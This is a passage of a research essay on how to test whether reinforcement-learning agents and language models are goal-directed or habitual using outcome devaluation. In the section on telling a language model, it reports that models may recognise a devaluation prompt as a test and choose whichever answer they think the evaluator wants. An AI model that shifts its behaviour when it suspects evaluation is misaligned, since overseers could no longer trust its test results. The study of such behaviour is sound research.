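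Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

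pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives it the cheese with probability 0.30, so right is better.

Suppose someone changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. If the change is pre-policy, the mouse chooses left and still gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If it is post-policy, the mouse keeps choosing right and gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time, even though it wants cheese just as much.

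The mouse could learn of the change from experience. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the same squares over and over, with a policy that can depend only on earlier episodes. The mouse can adapt if q changes for every episode from then on, but not if someone moves the cheese in just one episode after the mouse has finished learning.

Hammond and colleagues point out that, despite the names, the distinction depends on what the agents know, not on the order of events. In their example, a firm's automated hiring system has data on whether a worker went to university but not on whether the worker is hard-working. If someone forces the worker to attend without the firm's knowledge, the hiring system keeps its old rule. If a lottery decides who attends and the firm knows this, attendance is no longer a sign of hard work, and the best rule is to offer everyone a job.

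Setting A's reward to 0 after training is a post-policy intervention on the frozen network. A devaluation test requires a pre-policy intervention, because the agent must know that A is worthless when it decides what to do. The agent must also have learned this without pressing the lever for A. This rules out repeated episodes like the mouse's, which would amount to a rewarded test.

News of the devaluation may also reach only part of a system. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to changes that some agents know about and others do not. This could happen in a devaluation test if one language model learned that A was worthless while another model that had not learned this was pressing the levers.

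Kenton and colleagues also use pre-policy interventions to test whether an agent values something for its own sake. Suppose the mouse knows that its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If it then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

The same test would work for the agent that earns tokens to buy food. After the shop closes, the experimenter switches which lever produces tokens. If the agent knows about both changes and moves to the new lever, it values tokens for their own sake. If it has only a lookup response, it stays at the old lever. But a frozen network that has no information about these changes would also stay there, even if it did value tokens in this way.

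### Whether a frozen network is an agent

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A thermostat alone does not qualify, because if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

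They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The learned policy is not "in general" an agent, because it is frozen and won't adapt.

The words "in general" allow for networks that adapt within an episode. The network that Wang and colleagues trained came to favour whichever option gave more reward, although its weights did not change. Wang and colleagues describe its policy as fixed, because the network always uses the same rule to choose an action from the history of the episode. If "policy" instead means the network's current tendency to choose one option over the other, then the policy does change.

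In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the payoffs. They treat its policy at the second choice as depending on the result of the first, and the method classifies it as an agent. A frozen network that learns this way within an episode should presumably count as an agent too.

In a comment on the forum post announcing the work, *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), Ryan Carey pointed out that applying the definition to a physical system requires first deciding which part of it is the policy. He doubted that this decision has an objectively right answer, for example on whether a spinal reflex counts. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on a prior division of the variables. He suggested that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does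 from its designers, whereas "proper agents" such as humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

In a later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. They add that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. On this view, a frozen language model can adapt to some changes but not others.

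A network can respond appropriately to a change without adapting its policy. Suppose a frozen feedforward network receives an image of the squares and always steers the mouse towards the cheese. When the cheese moves, the mouse changes direction, but the rule "head for the cheese" is unchanged and still the best one. Changing the ice is a better test of adaptation. If p falls below 0.5, the mouse slips more often than not and should head *away* from the cheese. The network will keep steering towards it unless the image shows that the ice is worse and the network was trained to use that information.

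A network can also fail to meet the definition even if it accurately models the consequences of its actions. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if someone suitably informed them, and language makes it easy to inform them. A network may have no input through which anyone could inform it. It is then classed with the thermostat, even though the thermostat has no model to update.

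### What extinction does to a network

Unlike a rat, a frozen feedforward network cannot learn from the devalued outcome even in a rewarded test. For such a network, rewarded and extinction tests differ only in what it observes after a press. Leaving A in place may be the better choice. If every press in training produced a visible token, an empty tray after a press is a new situation for the network, and its response there may have little to do with what it learned.

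In a frozen network, the rewarded test also can't be used as an uptake check, as it can with rats. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as control rats in extinction, but less than the controls once pressing delivered pellets again. Experimenters can use this difference to check that rats have acquired the aversion. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, some rats that had received amphetamine ignored the devaluation in extinction. They pressed less in a later rewarded test, which confirmed that they had the aversion.

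A rewarded test can do this with a frozen network only if the network receives information about reward. The table shows whether changing only A's reward in the training program can affect each kind of agent's behavior.

| Frozen agent | Extinction test | Rewarded test |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, no reward input | No | No |
| Feedforward, last reward as an input | No | Yes, but only at the next choice |
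| Recurrent, no reward input | No | No |
| Recurrent, last reward as an input | No | Yes, until a reset |
| Language model | No | Only if its context reports the reward |
| Agent with external notes | No | Only if its context reports the reward, but notes can preserve the news for later episodes |

A network with memory can also learn during extinction that pressing no longer produces anything. It may then switch between levers or stop pressing, and neither response reflects A's value. This effect can be large in animals. *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* found that extinction effects dominated the results of devaluation tests in mice.

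To remove this effect, experimenters can run the same extinction test without devaluing anything, then compare both levers across the two conditions. Suppose a network can press left, press right or do nothing. In an ordinary session it presses each lever 50 times, and in extinction with no devaluation it presses each 30 times. After receiving the news that A is worthless, it presses left 12 times and right 30 times in extinction. The fall from 50 to 12 exaggerates the effect of the news, because 20 of those presses would have disappeared anyway. The effect of devaluation is:

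(30 − 12) − (30 − 30) = 18 presses

Without the option of doing nothing, a network has to press one lever or the other at every step, so it cannot press both less often.

Comparing the two levers within a single test is sometimes enough to detect devaluation despite extinction. In *The role of serotonin 1B in the representation of outcomes*, rats pressed less and less over a five-minute extinction test, but comparing the levers still revealed an overall effect of devaluation. This works only if extinction affects pressing on both levers equally.

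Extinction may not reduce two actions equally if one has been rewarded more often than the other. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats worked under both a rich and a lean schedule of rewards. In extinction, their responding fell further below its usual rate under the lean schedule, even in the group whose reward had kept its value. If the devalued reward, A, came from the leaner of two levers, extinction alone could therefore produce a fall that looks like a selective effect of devaluation. The group with no devaluation can be used to measure and subtract that difference.

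Experimenters can make this comparison more precisely with networks than with animals. In the mouse experiment, each animal took the test on two consecutive days, once after eating its fill of the food it had earned and once after eating its fill of ordinary chow, so by the second day it had already been through extinction. With a network, the experimenter can save the weights and internal state, make two copies and give the devaluation information to only one of them.

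The experimenter can also repeat this thousands of times and record only the first press of each test. No press has gone unrewarded at that point, so extinction cannot have influenced the choice. The control copy should still receive a similar message, perhaps that a third outcome is worthless, because any unexpected input might change a network's behavior, much as a surprising meal changed the behavior of Bouton's rats.

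## News that arrives through observations

Observations can indicate to a frozen network that outcome A has lost its value. The network may encounter A again and receive its new reward, observe a cue previously paired with low value, or receive a statement that A is worthless. In each case, the information must be in the current observation or in the network's memory when the levers appear.

### Learning within an episode

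A network can learn from new rewards without changing its weights if training has built a way of learning into them. Wang and colleagues (2016) described a method for this called deep meta-reinforcement learning, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) described a very similar one in *RL²*.

During training, the program draws a new task for every episode, such as new payoff probabilities for the levers. The recurrent network chooses a lever, and at each step it updates its internal state h:

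new h = f(w, old h, observation, last action, last reward)

The next action depends on h. The training program adjusts the weights w to raise the total reward over whole episodes. Because the better lever varies between episodes, always pressing left yields no more reward on average than pressing at random. The weights that yield the most reward make h record which actions have been rewarded and make later actions depend on that record. Training builds a learning rule into w, and the rule keeps working after the weights are frozen. If left has been rewarded twice and right has failed twice, h changes so that left becomes more likely. After the opposite results, the same weights make right more likely.

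Duan and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems. With five levers and ten presses, random choice earned 5.0 rewards on average, while the network earned 6.7, the same as the best hand-designed method. With 50 levers and 500 presses, the network earned about 439 and the best hand-designed method 464. The network kept h from one episode to the next and cleared it only when the task changed, so h could still hold information from a devaluation episode during a test in the next one.

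The learned rule can be much faster than the one that produced it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a network's weights with a learning rate of 0.00005. With the weights frozen, the network adjusted its choices at a rate orders of magnitude higher, and faster still when payoffs changed often.

Researchers now study the same ability in transformers, the networks behind current language models, and call it in-context reinforcement learning. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) describes a transformer that estimates values from its context, with the same hand-set weights for tasks with different rewards and rules. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), a transformer trained only on random nine-state problems was tested on a new kind of task, crossing a small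 grid with a cliff. After every 20 steps, it used what had happened to revise a short list of numbers that determined the action values. It reached the goal in every episode and took 4.56 steps on average, compared with a best possible average of 4.50.

That transformer would probably fail a devaluation test, though, because it had learned SARSA, a textbook model-free method. Encountering a worthless A away from the levers would not change its stored value for pressing the left lever. In-context learning is therefore not enough, because the learned rule must also connect the new value of A with the action that produces A.

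Some networks behave as if they do this. In 2018, Wang and colleagues used a task in which each of two actions usually leads to its own second screen but sometimes leads to the other one. Suppose the first action leads to the second action's usual screen, and that screen gives a reward. A model-free agent repeats the first action. An agent that uses the structure of the task switches to the second action, because it leads to the rewarded screen more often. The network, with its weights frozen, tended to switch. But it had trained on this task, so it may have learned which patterns of results call for a switch without working out the consequences of each action.

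Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, analysed a transformer trained on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. The transformer stored partial results of its computations in its memory of earlier steps and read them back when choosing, a strategy that fitted neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. If partial results like these already include A's old value, news about A might not affect the choice, even in a network that can plan.

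### Which encounters keep the test valid

Suppose the two-lever agent is a recurrent network that receives its last action and last reward as inputs. It has earned A from the left lever and B from the right, each worth 1. The experimenter then removes the levers, delivers A several times with a reward of 0 and B several times with a reward of 1, and returns the levers for an extinction test. Before the test, the network has never received a low reward for pressing left. If it prefers the right lever, it must therefore have combined two facts from different parts of the episode: the left lever produces A, and A now gives a reward of 0.

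The test loses this property if the levers stay in place and pressing left delivers the worthless A, because it then becomes a rewarded test. A 2018 simulation by Wang and colleagues shows that a network needs little information about outcomes to pass such a test. They copied an experiment in which blocking rats' dopamine signals when food arrived from one lever made the rats choose that lever less. Their network received a comparable signal as an input, measuring how far each reward differed from what it had predicted. When they lowered the signal after rewards from one lever, the frozen network received the news through that lever's own results, and its preference moved away from the lever.

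Free deliveries can spoil the test in the same way if the experimenter overlooks the last-action input. If the network's final action before the levers disappeared was a left press, this input may still be set to "left" when the first free A arrives. The network then can't distinguish that delivery from a left press that earned no reward. A few empty steps before the first delivery, with the input set to "no action", would prevent this.

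The tasks used in training also affect how a network behaves during extinction. In some of their experiments, Wang and colleagues linked the payoffs of the two levers, so a result on one was also information about the other. Suppose a network has trained only on problems where one lever is good whenever the other is bad. If a left press goes unrewarded during extinction, the network may switch to the right lever for that reason alone, then switch back when the right lever goes unrewarded too. Recording only the first press avoids this problem.

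Old evidence can also outweigh the news. Suppose a network has received A 50 times with a reward of 1 and then five times with a reward of 0. If its learned rule averages all 55 encounters, the network values A at 0.91 and will barely favour the right lever. If the rule instead updates the value at a rate of 0.3, the network values A at about 0.17. This difference can arise even if both networks have learned equally well that the left lever produces A.

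Run and Ding (2026) survey this problem of stale context in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They argue that good scores on new tasks do not show that an agent can adapt when rewards change partway through a task, because in a new task all the evidence in context still applies. They recommend measuring how quickly the agent recovers after a change and how much outdated evidence misleads it. Further training may help, since the findings of *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how language-model agents use the experience they retain.

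After the free deliveries, an experimenter can check whether the network has registered A's new value by copying the network, including its memory, and offering the copy a direct choice between A and B. The original takes no part in this check, so the check can't affect the lever test the way a second taste can in a rat. If the copy chooses B but the original presses both levers equally, the network has registered A's new value and isn't using it to choose between levers. One possible reason is that every reward in training followed a press, so the network never had to learn what a free delivery implies about a lever.

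Recurrent networks can also track something like satiety from their own history. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), simulated agents foraged for food. The recurrent agents could work out from memory how full they were, and their estimates of future reward varied with their fullness. The feedforward agents could not work out their fullness because they had no memory and no other information about it. An experimenter could therefore let a recurrent agent eat its fill of A before the test, but would still have to show that fullness affects the value of A more than that of B.

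### A cue that has gone with low value

A cue can indicate that A has lost its value without A being delivered again. Suppose that in other tasks, with no levers, gold tokens have always yielded reward and grey ones never have. The experimenter shows the network a grey A, removes it and brings back the levers. To avoid the left lever because A has lost its value, the network must apply what it learned about grey tokens to A and then connect A with pressing left.

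If the experimenter paints the left lever grey instead, the network can avoid grey things whether or not it has learned what the lever produces. A cue that appeared with the levers during training has a similar problem, because the network may have a lookup response to it. The table shows what this reasoning implies for each kind of news.

| What the network observes before an extinction test | Would a preference for the right lever show knowledge of outcomes? |
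|---|---|
| A arrives with a reward of 0, levers absent | Yes |
| Left press, then A with a reward of 0 | No |
| A grey A, levers absent | Yes, if grey never appeared with these levers |
| A grey left lever | No |
| "A tokens are worthless" | Yes, if nothing in context says which lever to avoid |
| "The left lever no longer earns anything useful" | No |

A "yes" in the table still assumes that the experimenter has swapped A and B across runs.

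### Telling people that an outcome is worthless

Experiments on people often devalue an outcome with a statement. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015), participants played two interleaved games online, one for gold coins and one for silver, with each coin worth 25 cents. Participants learned from the instructions that the container for each colour could fill up, after which any further coins of that colour would be lost. Every choice cost one cent, so continuing to play for lost coins wasted money.

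Gillan and colleagues separated the news about value from the end of feedback. They first told participants that they would no longer see the results of their choices but that the game was otherwise the same. After four trials without feedback, participants saw a message that one container was full. They then had four seconds to collect coins from a display of ten gold and ten silver ones. They took an average of 5.4 coins of the colour that still had value and 0.6 of the other. Performance on this check did not predict whether participants stopped playing for the worthless coins, so failure to take in the message probably doesn't explain why some continued.

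de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, used several ways of delivering the news. In one experiment, participants pressed pedals to avoid mild shocks to either wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants that no more shocks would come there. Afterwards, participants rated how confident they had been of this, and the two groups averaged 86 and 83 out of 100. In a similar experiment with unpleasant noises, the experimenters removed one earpiece. All participants in both experiments also correctly reported which signal had gone with which shock or noise.

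A third experiment used an imaginary stock market crash. Before each block of trials, participants saw four kinds of coin for ten seconds, two of them crossed out, and learned that responding for these would now reduce their score. In the test that followed, which de Wit and colleagues called "nominal extinction", participants saw no results but knew that their responses still counted. Six of the 43 participants seemed to misunderstand the instructions, and some responded more for the crossed-out coins than for the others. In two more experiments, participants ate one snack until they no longer wanted it and, as a check, rated how much they wanted each snack.

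These procedures give people different amounts of help. Participants who see a full container have to work out what to do about it. In the stock market task, participants were told that they should hold back responses for crossed-out coins, but they still had to remember which picture went with which coin. De Wit and colleagues suggest that such abstract instructions may encourage goal-directed thinking and so hide a habit.

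Being told something can also have different effects from experiencing it, even when behaviour looks the same at first. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks after seeing it, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told about them. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only been told did not react.

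### Telling a language model

A language model can receive the same kind of statement in its context. Suppose a model has been pressing the left lever for tokens and is then told in a new message that tokens no longer buy anything. If it switches to the right-hand lever, it has probably used the connection between the left lever and tokens. But it is less clear why it had been working for the tokens.

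The model may be doing what the user seems to want. A statement that tokens are worthless can look like a request to stop collecting them, just as the stock market instructions were a request to hold back. If the user's original instruction to earn tokens is still in the context and nobody has withdrawn it, obedience may also lead the model to keep earning them, even though it has registered that they are useless. To reduce the problem, the experimenter could give no instruction about tokens and put the news in a document, such as a shop's closure notice, that the model reads for another purpose.

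The model may also not believe the statement. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, needed models to accept false and often implausible claims, such as that OpenAI's leadership required one style of programming loop over another. They expected models to disbelieve such claims in a prompt, so they used further training instead. In a devaluation test, a model that doesn't believe the shop has closed still has reason to keep pressing. Asking it whether the shop has closed is a weak check of whether it has accepted the message, since it can repeat the message without relying on it. A better check is to give it a free choice between a token and something else of value, as in the coin display.

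Højmark and colleagues also avoid the prompt because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one of their examples, a model treated the automated grader's stated preference as a trap and followed the company's leadership instead. Another model, GPT-5.5, took the contrast between user and grader for a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. The researchers picked these examples for illustration, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

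A devaluation test is easy to recognise, because the model receives a message that one reward is worthless and must then immediately choose between earning that reward and earning another. A model whose training data described the procedure could choose either reward, depending on which result it infers the experimenter is looking for. Human participants can also guess an experiment's purpose, but most have not read the literature on it.

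### Forecasting the result from text

A language model might also switch levers because its training text describes what people do when a reward becomes worthless. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation and propose a test of it called the forecast, in which other language models read what the model under study will read and predict what it will do. If they can predict the result from that text alone, the result may be no more than a likely continuation of the text.

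The rules are meant to keep the forecasts independent. The experimenters use at least two forecasting models, none from the developer of the model under study, and if possible include one that finished training before the study appeared. They ask each forecasting model whether it is familiar with the study. Each then makes one prediction for a person who reads the material and another for a model that reads it, and repeats both under several wordings. The experimenters decide beforehand how close a prediction must be to count as a match, and judge closeness against the variation between repeated runs of the experiment.

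Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a 2025 study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell again after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes, but not the score in each condition. In new runs, the score of one of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell more after the relaxation texts than in any forecast.

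If there is a match, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The model may still have the process in question, because a model with that process would give the same answers. A miss that holds up over repeated runs rules out the extrapolation explanation only relative to the forecasting models used. Schulz and Scheuber treat such a miss as a reason to look inside the network, since other explanations remain, such as the model playing a learned character or habitually favouring one answer format.

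They also sketch a devaluation test for an agent trained by rewards. The experimenter would either tell the agent that the outcome is worthless or, in a separate phase, set its reward to zero without telling the agent. If the agent is frozen, the second method works only if its inputs include rewards during that phase. They expect that forecasts might predict even that an agent will keep acting for the devalued outcome after long training, because text about habits describes this behavior.

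A forecast of the two-lever agent's behavior would very likely match, since almost any reader of "left earns tokens" and "tokens are now worthless" would predict fewer left presses. The prediction is harder if the agent learned which lever earns tokens in training and its context doesn't include that information. A forecasting model that reads only the message then can't tell which lever the agent will avoid. If the agent reliably avoids the left one, it has used something it learned in training. But the forecasting models failed only because they lacked that information, so their failure does not show why the agent gave up the tokens. The agent could still be doing what a sensible person would do according to text. For changes that training has put into the weights, Schulz and Scheuber propose a different control, an untrained copy that receives the training history in words.

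### A change with no visible trace

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, changed the value of something for language models without changing the text the models read. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a network's internal activity while it runs. To find the pattern, they recorded each model's activity on short passages describing good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad ones, such as dread and frustration. The pattern was the difference between the two averages, after removing directions that also varied in neutral text.

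Each session used two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The model visited each zone six times and wrote a few sentences about its experience there. Berg and Kaiser steered the model only during visits to one of the zones. They then switched the steering off and asked it to choose which zone to continue in. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

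Part of this effect came through ordinary observations. Steering made the model write more pleasant or more unpleasant descriptions, which were still in its context when it chose. When the experimenters had the model process the same text again without steering, the text still influenced the choice. Berg and Kaiser call this the text channel.

To look for any other effect, they had the model write all its descriptions without steering. They then ran the finished text through the model several times, steering it in different directions and by different amounts while it processed the passages about one zone. As a language model reads, it stores the results of its computations for each piece of text in a key-value cache and uses them when it processes later text. The visible text was now identical in every condition, and only the contents of the cache differed. They measured preference as:

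choice margin = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

A margin of 0 means that the model is equally likely to name either zone, and a margin of 1 means that it names the steered zone about 73 per cent of the time when it picks one of the two. The effect of the hidden difference is the margin with a steered cache minus the margin with an unsteered one. In OLMo-2-32B, the model studied most closely, this effect rose steadily with the dose of positive steering.

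Several controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance would have had this effect. Random patterns of equal strength had much smaller effects. The effect reversed when the models were asked which zone to avoid. After strong steering, most models could still repeat the passages about as accurately as before, so the steering had not simply garbled their record of the text. The effect was clear in five of the seven models tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. It was nearly absent in OLMo before fine-tuning and emerged mainly during preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

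In the fixed-text experiment, only the memory m in π(a | w, o, g, m) differed between conditions, and the experimenters had changed it directly. The weights and observations stayed the same, and there was no separate goal input. Schulz and Scheuber would call this a perturbation. Forecasting models would have no basis for predicting a difference, because they would receive the same text in every condition. However, the steering pattern still came from written descriptions of feelings, so the model could be acting on what it has learned from text about good and bad experiences.

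The new value also seems to be attached to the zone rather than to the model's own experience of it. Steering passages about visits by someone called Maya changed the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The effect resembles a change in R(A), the agent's estimate of what the outcome is worth to anyone who gets it.

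This is not yet an outcome devaluation test, because the models chose between the zones by name and had never learned an action that led to either. The final question was more like offering a rat two foods than giving it two levers. To make it a devaluation test, an experimenter could train a model to press levers for A and B, steer it towards the negative pattern while it processes a passage about A that mentions no levers, and then test the levers in extinction with the steering off. The model would have no statement to obey, disbelieve or recognise as a test. The direct choice between zones could then serve as the uptake check.

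## News that arrives through a goal input

With a goal input, an experimenter can devalue an outcome by changing a number, so the network does not have to infer the new value from observations that may be ambiguous or unreliable. The new value applies at every step until someone changes it back, much as a sated rat stays full. However, a network can learn the right response to each setting of this input without learning what its actions lead to.

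### Policies that take a goal

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), chooses an action a from the situation s and a goal g. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) sets out the usual version, which comes from earlier work by Schaul and colleagues. Each goal has its own reward function, r_g(s, a). The training program draws a starting situation and a goal for every episode, and the goal stays the same until the episode ends. The value of an action now depends on the goal as well:

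Q(s, a, g) = the total r_g the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s

Suppose the goal "A" gives a reward of 1 for outcome A and 0 for outcome B, and the goal "B" does the opposite. If the left lever produces A, then Q(levers, left, "A") is 1 and Q(levers, left, "B") is 0. When the goal changes from "A" to "B", a well-trained network switches to the right lever at its next choice, without any change to its weights.

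A goal that names a single target can't express that A is worth half as much as it was. A more flexible version makes the reward a weighted sum of outcomes and gives the network the weights:

reward = μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + μ₃r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the amount of the first outcome the agent has just received, and the weight μ₁ is how much that outcome is currently worth. To devalue A, the experimenter sets A's weight to 0 and leaves the other weights unchanged. A negative weight means the outcome is something to avoid. For example, salt might have a weight of −1 for a well-fed rat and +1 for a rat that is short of salt.

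### A network with four needs

Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, trained networks with weights of this kind, which they treat as needs. Their agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with four rooms, which supply water, food, sleep and play. When it enters a room, it receives a reward equal to its current need for what the room supplies, and that need drops to zero. The other needs grow by 1 at each step until they reach a ceiling.

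The best strategy depends on the ceiling. An agent that steps back and forth between two rooms earns 1 per step. An agent that tours all four rooms spends three steps in each. It earns 9 on arrival, because the need there has been growing for nine steps, then 0 and 1, for an average of 3.33 per step. If the ceiling is 1, the same tour earns only 0.67 per step, and going back and forth is better.

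Shuvaev and colleagues trained 41 networks with different ceilings, and the networks found the best strategy for each ceiling. Another 41 earned rewards by the same rules but received zeros in place of their needs. Only one of these learned the tour, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random. This comparison mostly concerns learning, because a trained network could walk the tour from its position alone, by always turning the same way at the same square. The need signal seems to have helped because it made distant rewards easier to predict.

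There is better evidence that one set of weights can support different behaviour when needs change. Shuvaev and colleagues trained another network on ceilings from 1 to 10, with the ceiling as an extra input, and it switched strategy as soon as that input changed. With a ceiling of 15, which it had never encountered, it toured the rooms with a two-step pause in one of them and earned 3.36 per step. That is only slightly more than the ordinary tour earns, but the network had not used this route in training.

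If the experimenter set the need for food to zero in this task, the network might still head for the food room, because it learned in an environment where needs grow back and food could be valuable again by the time it arrived. This resembles satiety more than a lasting aversion. For a lasting devaluation, the experimenter would have to hold the need at zero, and training would have to include needs that stay at zero. Without that training, the network would be in much the same position as the rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty.

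### Goal inputs and observations

In these networks, 36 numbers give the agent's position and four give its needs. All 40 enter the same first layer, so it isn't obvious why the four should count as a goal and the other 36 as an observation.

In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, an earlier version of the same work, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) suggest that a need changes slowly and that a single action barely affects it, whereas position can change with every action. But the weather changes slowly too, and it is not a goal. Their task also fits this description poorly, since one step into the food room takes the need for food from 9 to 0.

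Training history distinguishes goal inputs from observations more clearly. An input is a goal input if the reward for the *same outcome* depended on it during training. Suppose there is a lamp above the two levers. In one version of the task, the lamp lights up when the levers have swapped outcomes, so that the left lever now produces B. The best action depends on the lamp, but A is worth 1 whether the lamp is on or off, so the lamp is an observation. In another version, the lamp lights up when A is worth nothing. The lamp is then a goal input, even if it reaches the network as a few bright pixels in an image.

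An experimenter can check this in the training program by changing the signal while holding the situation, action and outcome fixed, and seeing whether the reward changes. The network must also have received the signal while it was learning. In the networks that received zeros, training never adjusted the weights attached to the need inputs, because an input of zero produces no correction to its weights. Connecting the real needs afterwards would have an arbitrary effect on behaviour. An input added after training has the same problem, even if the experimenter calls it a goal input.

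This training history gave the network the opportunity to learn what the signal means for the value of A, but the network may instead have learned which lever to press under each signal.

### A two-entry table

Suppose the goal input varied while the agent was learning to use the levers. In some episodes only A had value, and in others only B did. The network could earn every available reward by storing this table:

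| Goal input (value of A, value of B) | Action |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Press left |
| (0, 1) | Press right |

When the experimenter sets A's value to 0 and B's to 1, this network moves to the right lever on the first press, in extinction. It moves back when the experimenter devalues B instead. It passes every control that works for animals. But neither line of the table includes what the levers produce. The network looks up a response, and the goal input is part of the signal that triggers it.

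A rat in a standard devaluation experiment is much less likely to pass the test this way, because it usually learns to use the levers in one bodily state, or before the food has ever made it ill. It has therefore had no chance to learn a separate response for the devalued condition. Goal-conditioned training, by contrast, normally covers as many combinations of situation and goal as possible.

Adding outcomes makes the table longer but doesn't remove the problem. In another task by Shuvaev and colleagues, an agent travelled between ten cities and had to visit three of them. Target cities had a weight of 1 and the others had a weight of 0. The trained network took the shortest route in 82 per cent of test examples. Changing a target's weight to 0 would very likely remove that city from the route, which would look like sensitivity to devaluation. However, ten cities yield only 120 sets of three,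 so the network's 10,000 training episodes probably included most or all of these sets. A table with fewer than 2,000 entries would cover every position and every set of remaining targets.

The network may not have stored such a table, but neither its score nor the two levers can show whether it did. Schulz and Scheuber point out that devaluation tasks are simple enough to have many solutions, so behaviour alone reveals little about which one an agent uses.

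### Combining the signal and the levers for the first time

To exclude the table, the experimenter can keep the changing signal and the levers apart until the test:

1. In a room without levers, A and B lie in plain view. The goal input varies between episodes, and the network learns to walk to whichever outcome has value.
2. In a second room, the left lever produces A and the right lever produces B. The goal input is always (1, 1), so both outcomes are worth having.
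3. The experimenter freezes the network, puts it in the lever room with the goal input at (0, 1), and runs an extinction test. A copy takes the same test at (1, 0).

The network has never received (0, 1) or (1, 0) while the levers were present, so training has not rewarded a particular press under either signal. If it presses the right lever when given (0, 1) and the left lever when given (1, 0), it has probably combined what the signal means with what each lever produces.

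"Probably" is necessary because a network always produces some response to a new combination of inputs, and that response can be right by accident. If each lever is equally likely under each signal, one network in four will choose the right lever under both. Running thousands of copies of one network doesn't help, because they all share the same accidental responses. The experimenter has to train several networks from scratch, with the levers' outcomes exchanged in half of them. The positions of A and B in the first room also have to vary. If A is always on the left there, the network could learn "go left at (1, 0)" and apply that rule to the levers.

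Reinforcement learning researchers study a broader version of this problem, called stitching. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) describes it as solving new combinations of familiar states and goals. Networks often fail at this, and *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that more training data does not guarantee success when a state and a goal appeared separately in training but never together. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) notes similar failures with unseen outcomes in networks trained to imitate past actions, given the outcome they should achieve.

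Experimenters can also easily be wrong about which combinations are new. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* found that in a popular set of benchmarks meant to test for stitching, the "unseen" pairs of state and goal appeared in the data. In the lever design, the experimenter should search the training records for any episode with levers and a signal other than (1, 1). Some training methods create such episodes automatically by replaying an old episode as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. A left press made at (1, 1) could then be stored as a successful example of pursuing A alone, which would let the network rely on a memorized table again.

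A weakness of this design is that both levers in the second room give a reward of 1, so the network earns the same reward whether or not it learns which lever produces A. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that trained networks usually don't pick up information of this kind. Rats, however, do pick it up. In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water there. When they returned hungry or thirsty, they ran to the one they needed.

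Lampinen and colleagues describe the failure using an input x and two tasks, t and t′. A network trains on x with task t and learns t′ from other examples. Training on x with t generally does not store the answer to t′ on x in the network's weights, even if the network can do t′ on x when x is in its context. For example, a language model that learns "Plato taught Aristotle" as the answer to one question may not be able to answer the reverse question later, although it can do so easily with the sentence in its context. In the lever design, x is the lever room, t is the goal (1, 1) and t′ is the goal (0, 1). Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes combine facts from separate training documents, but usually with low accuracy.

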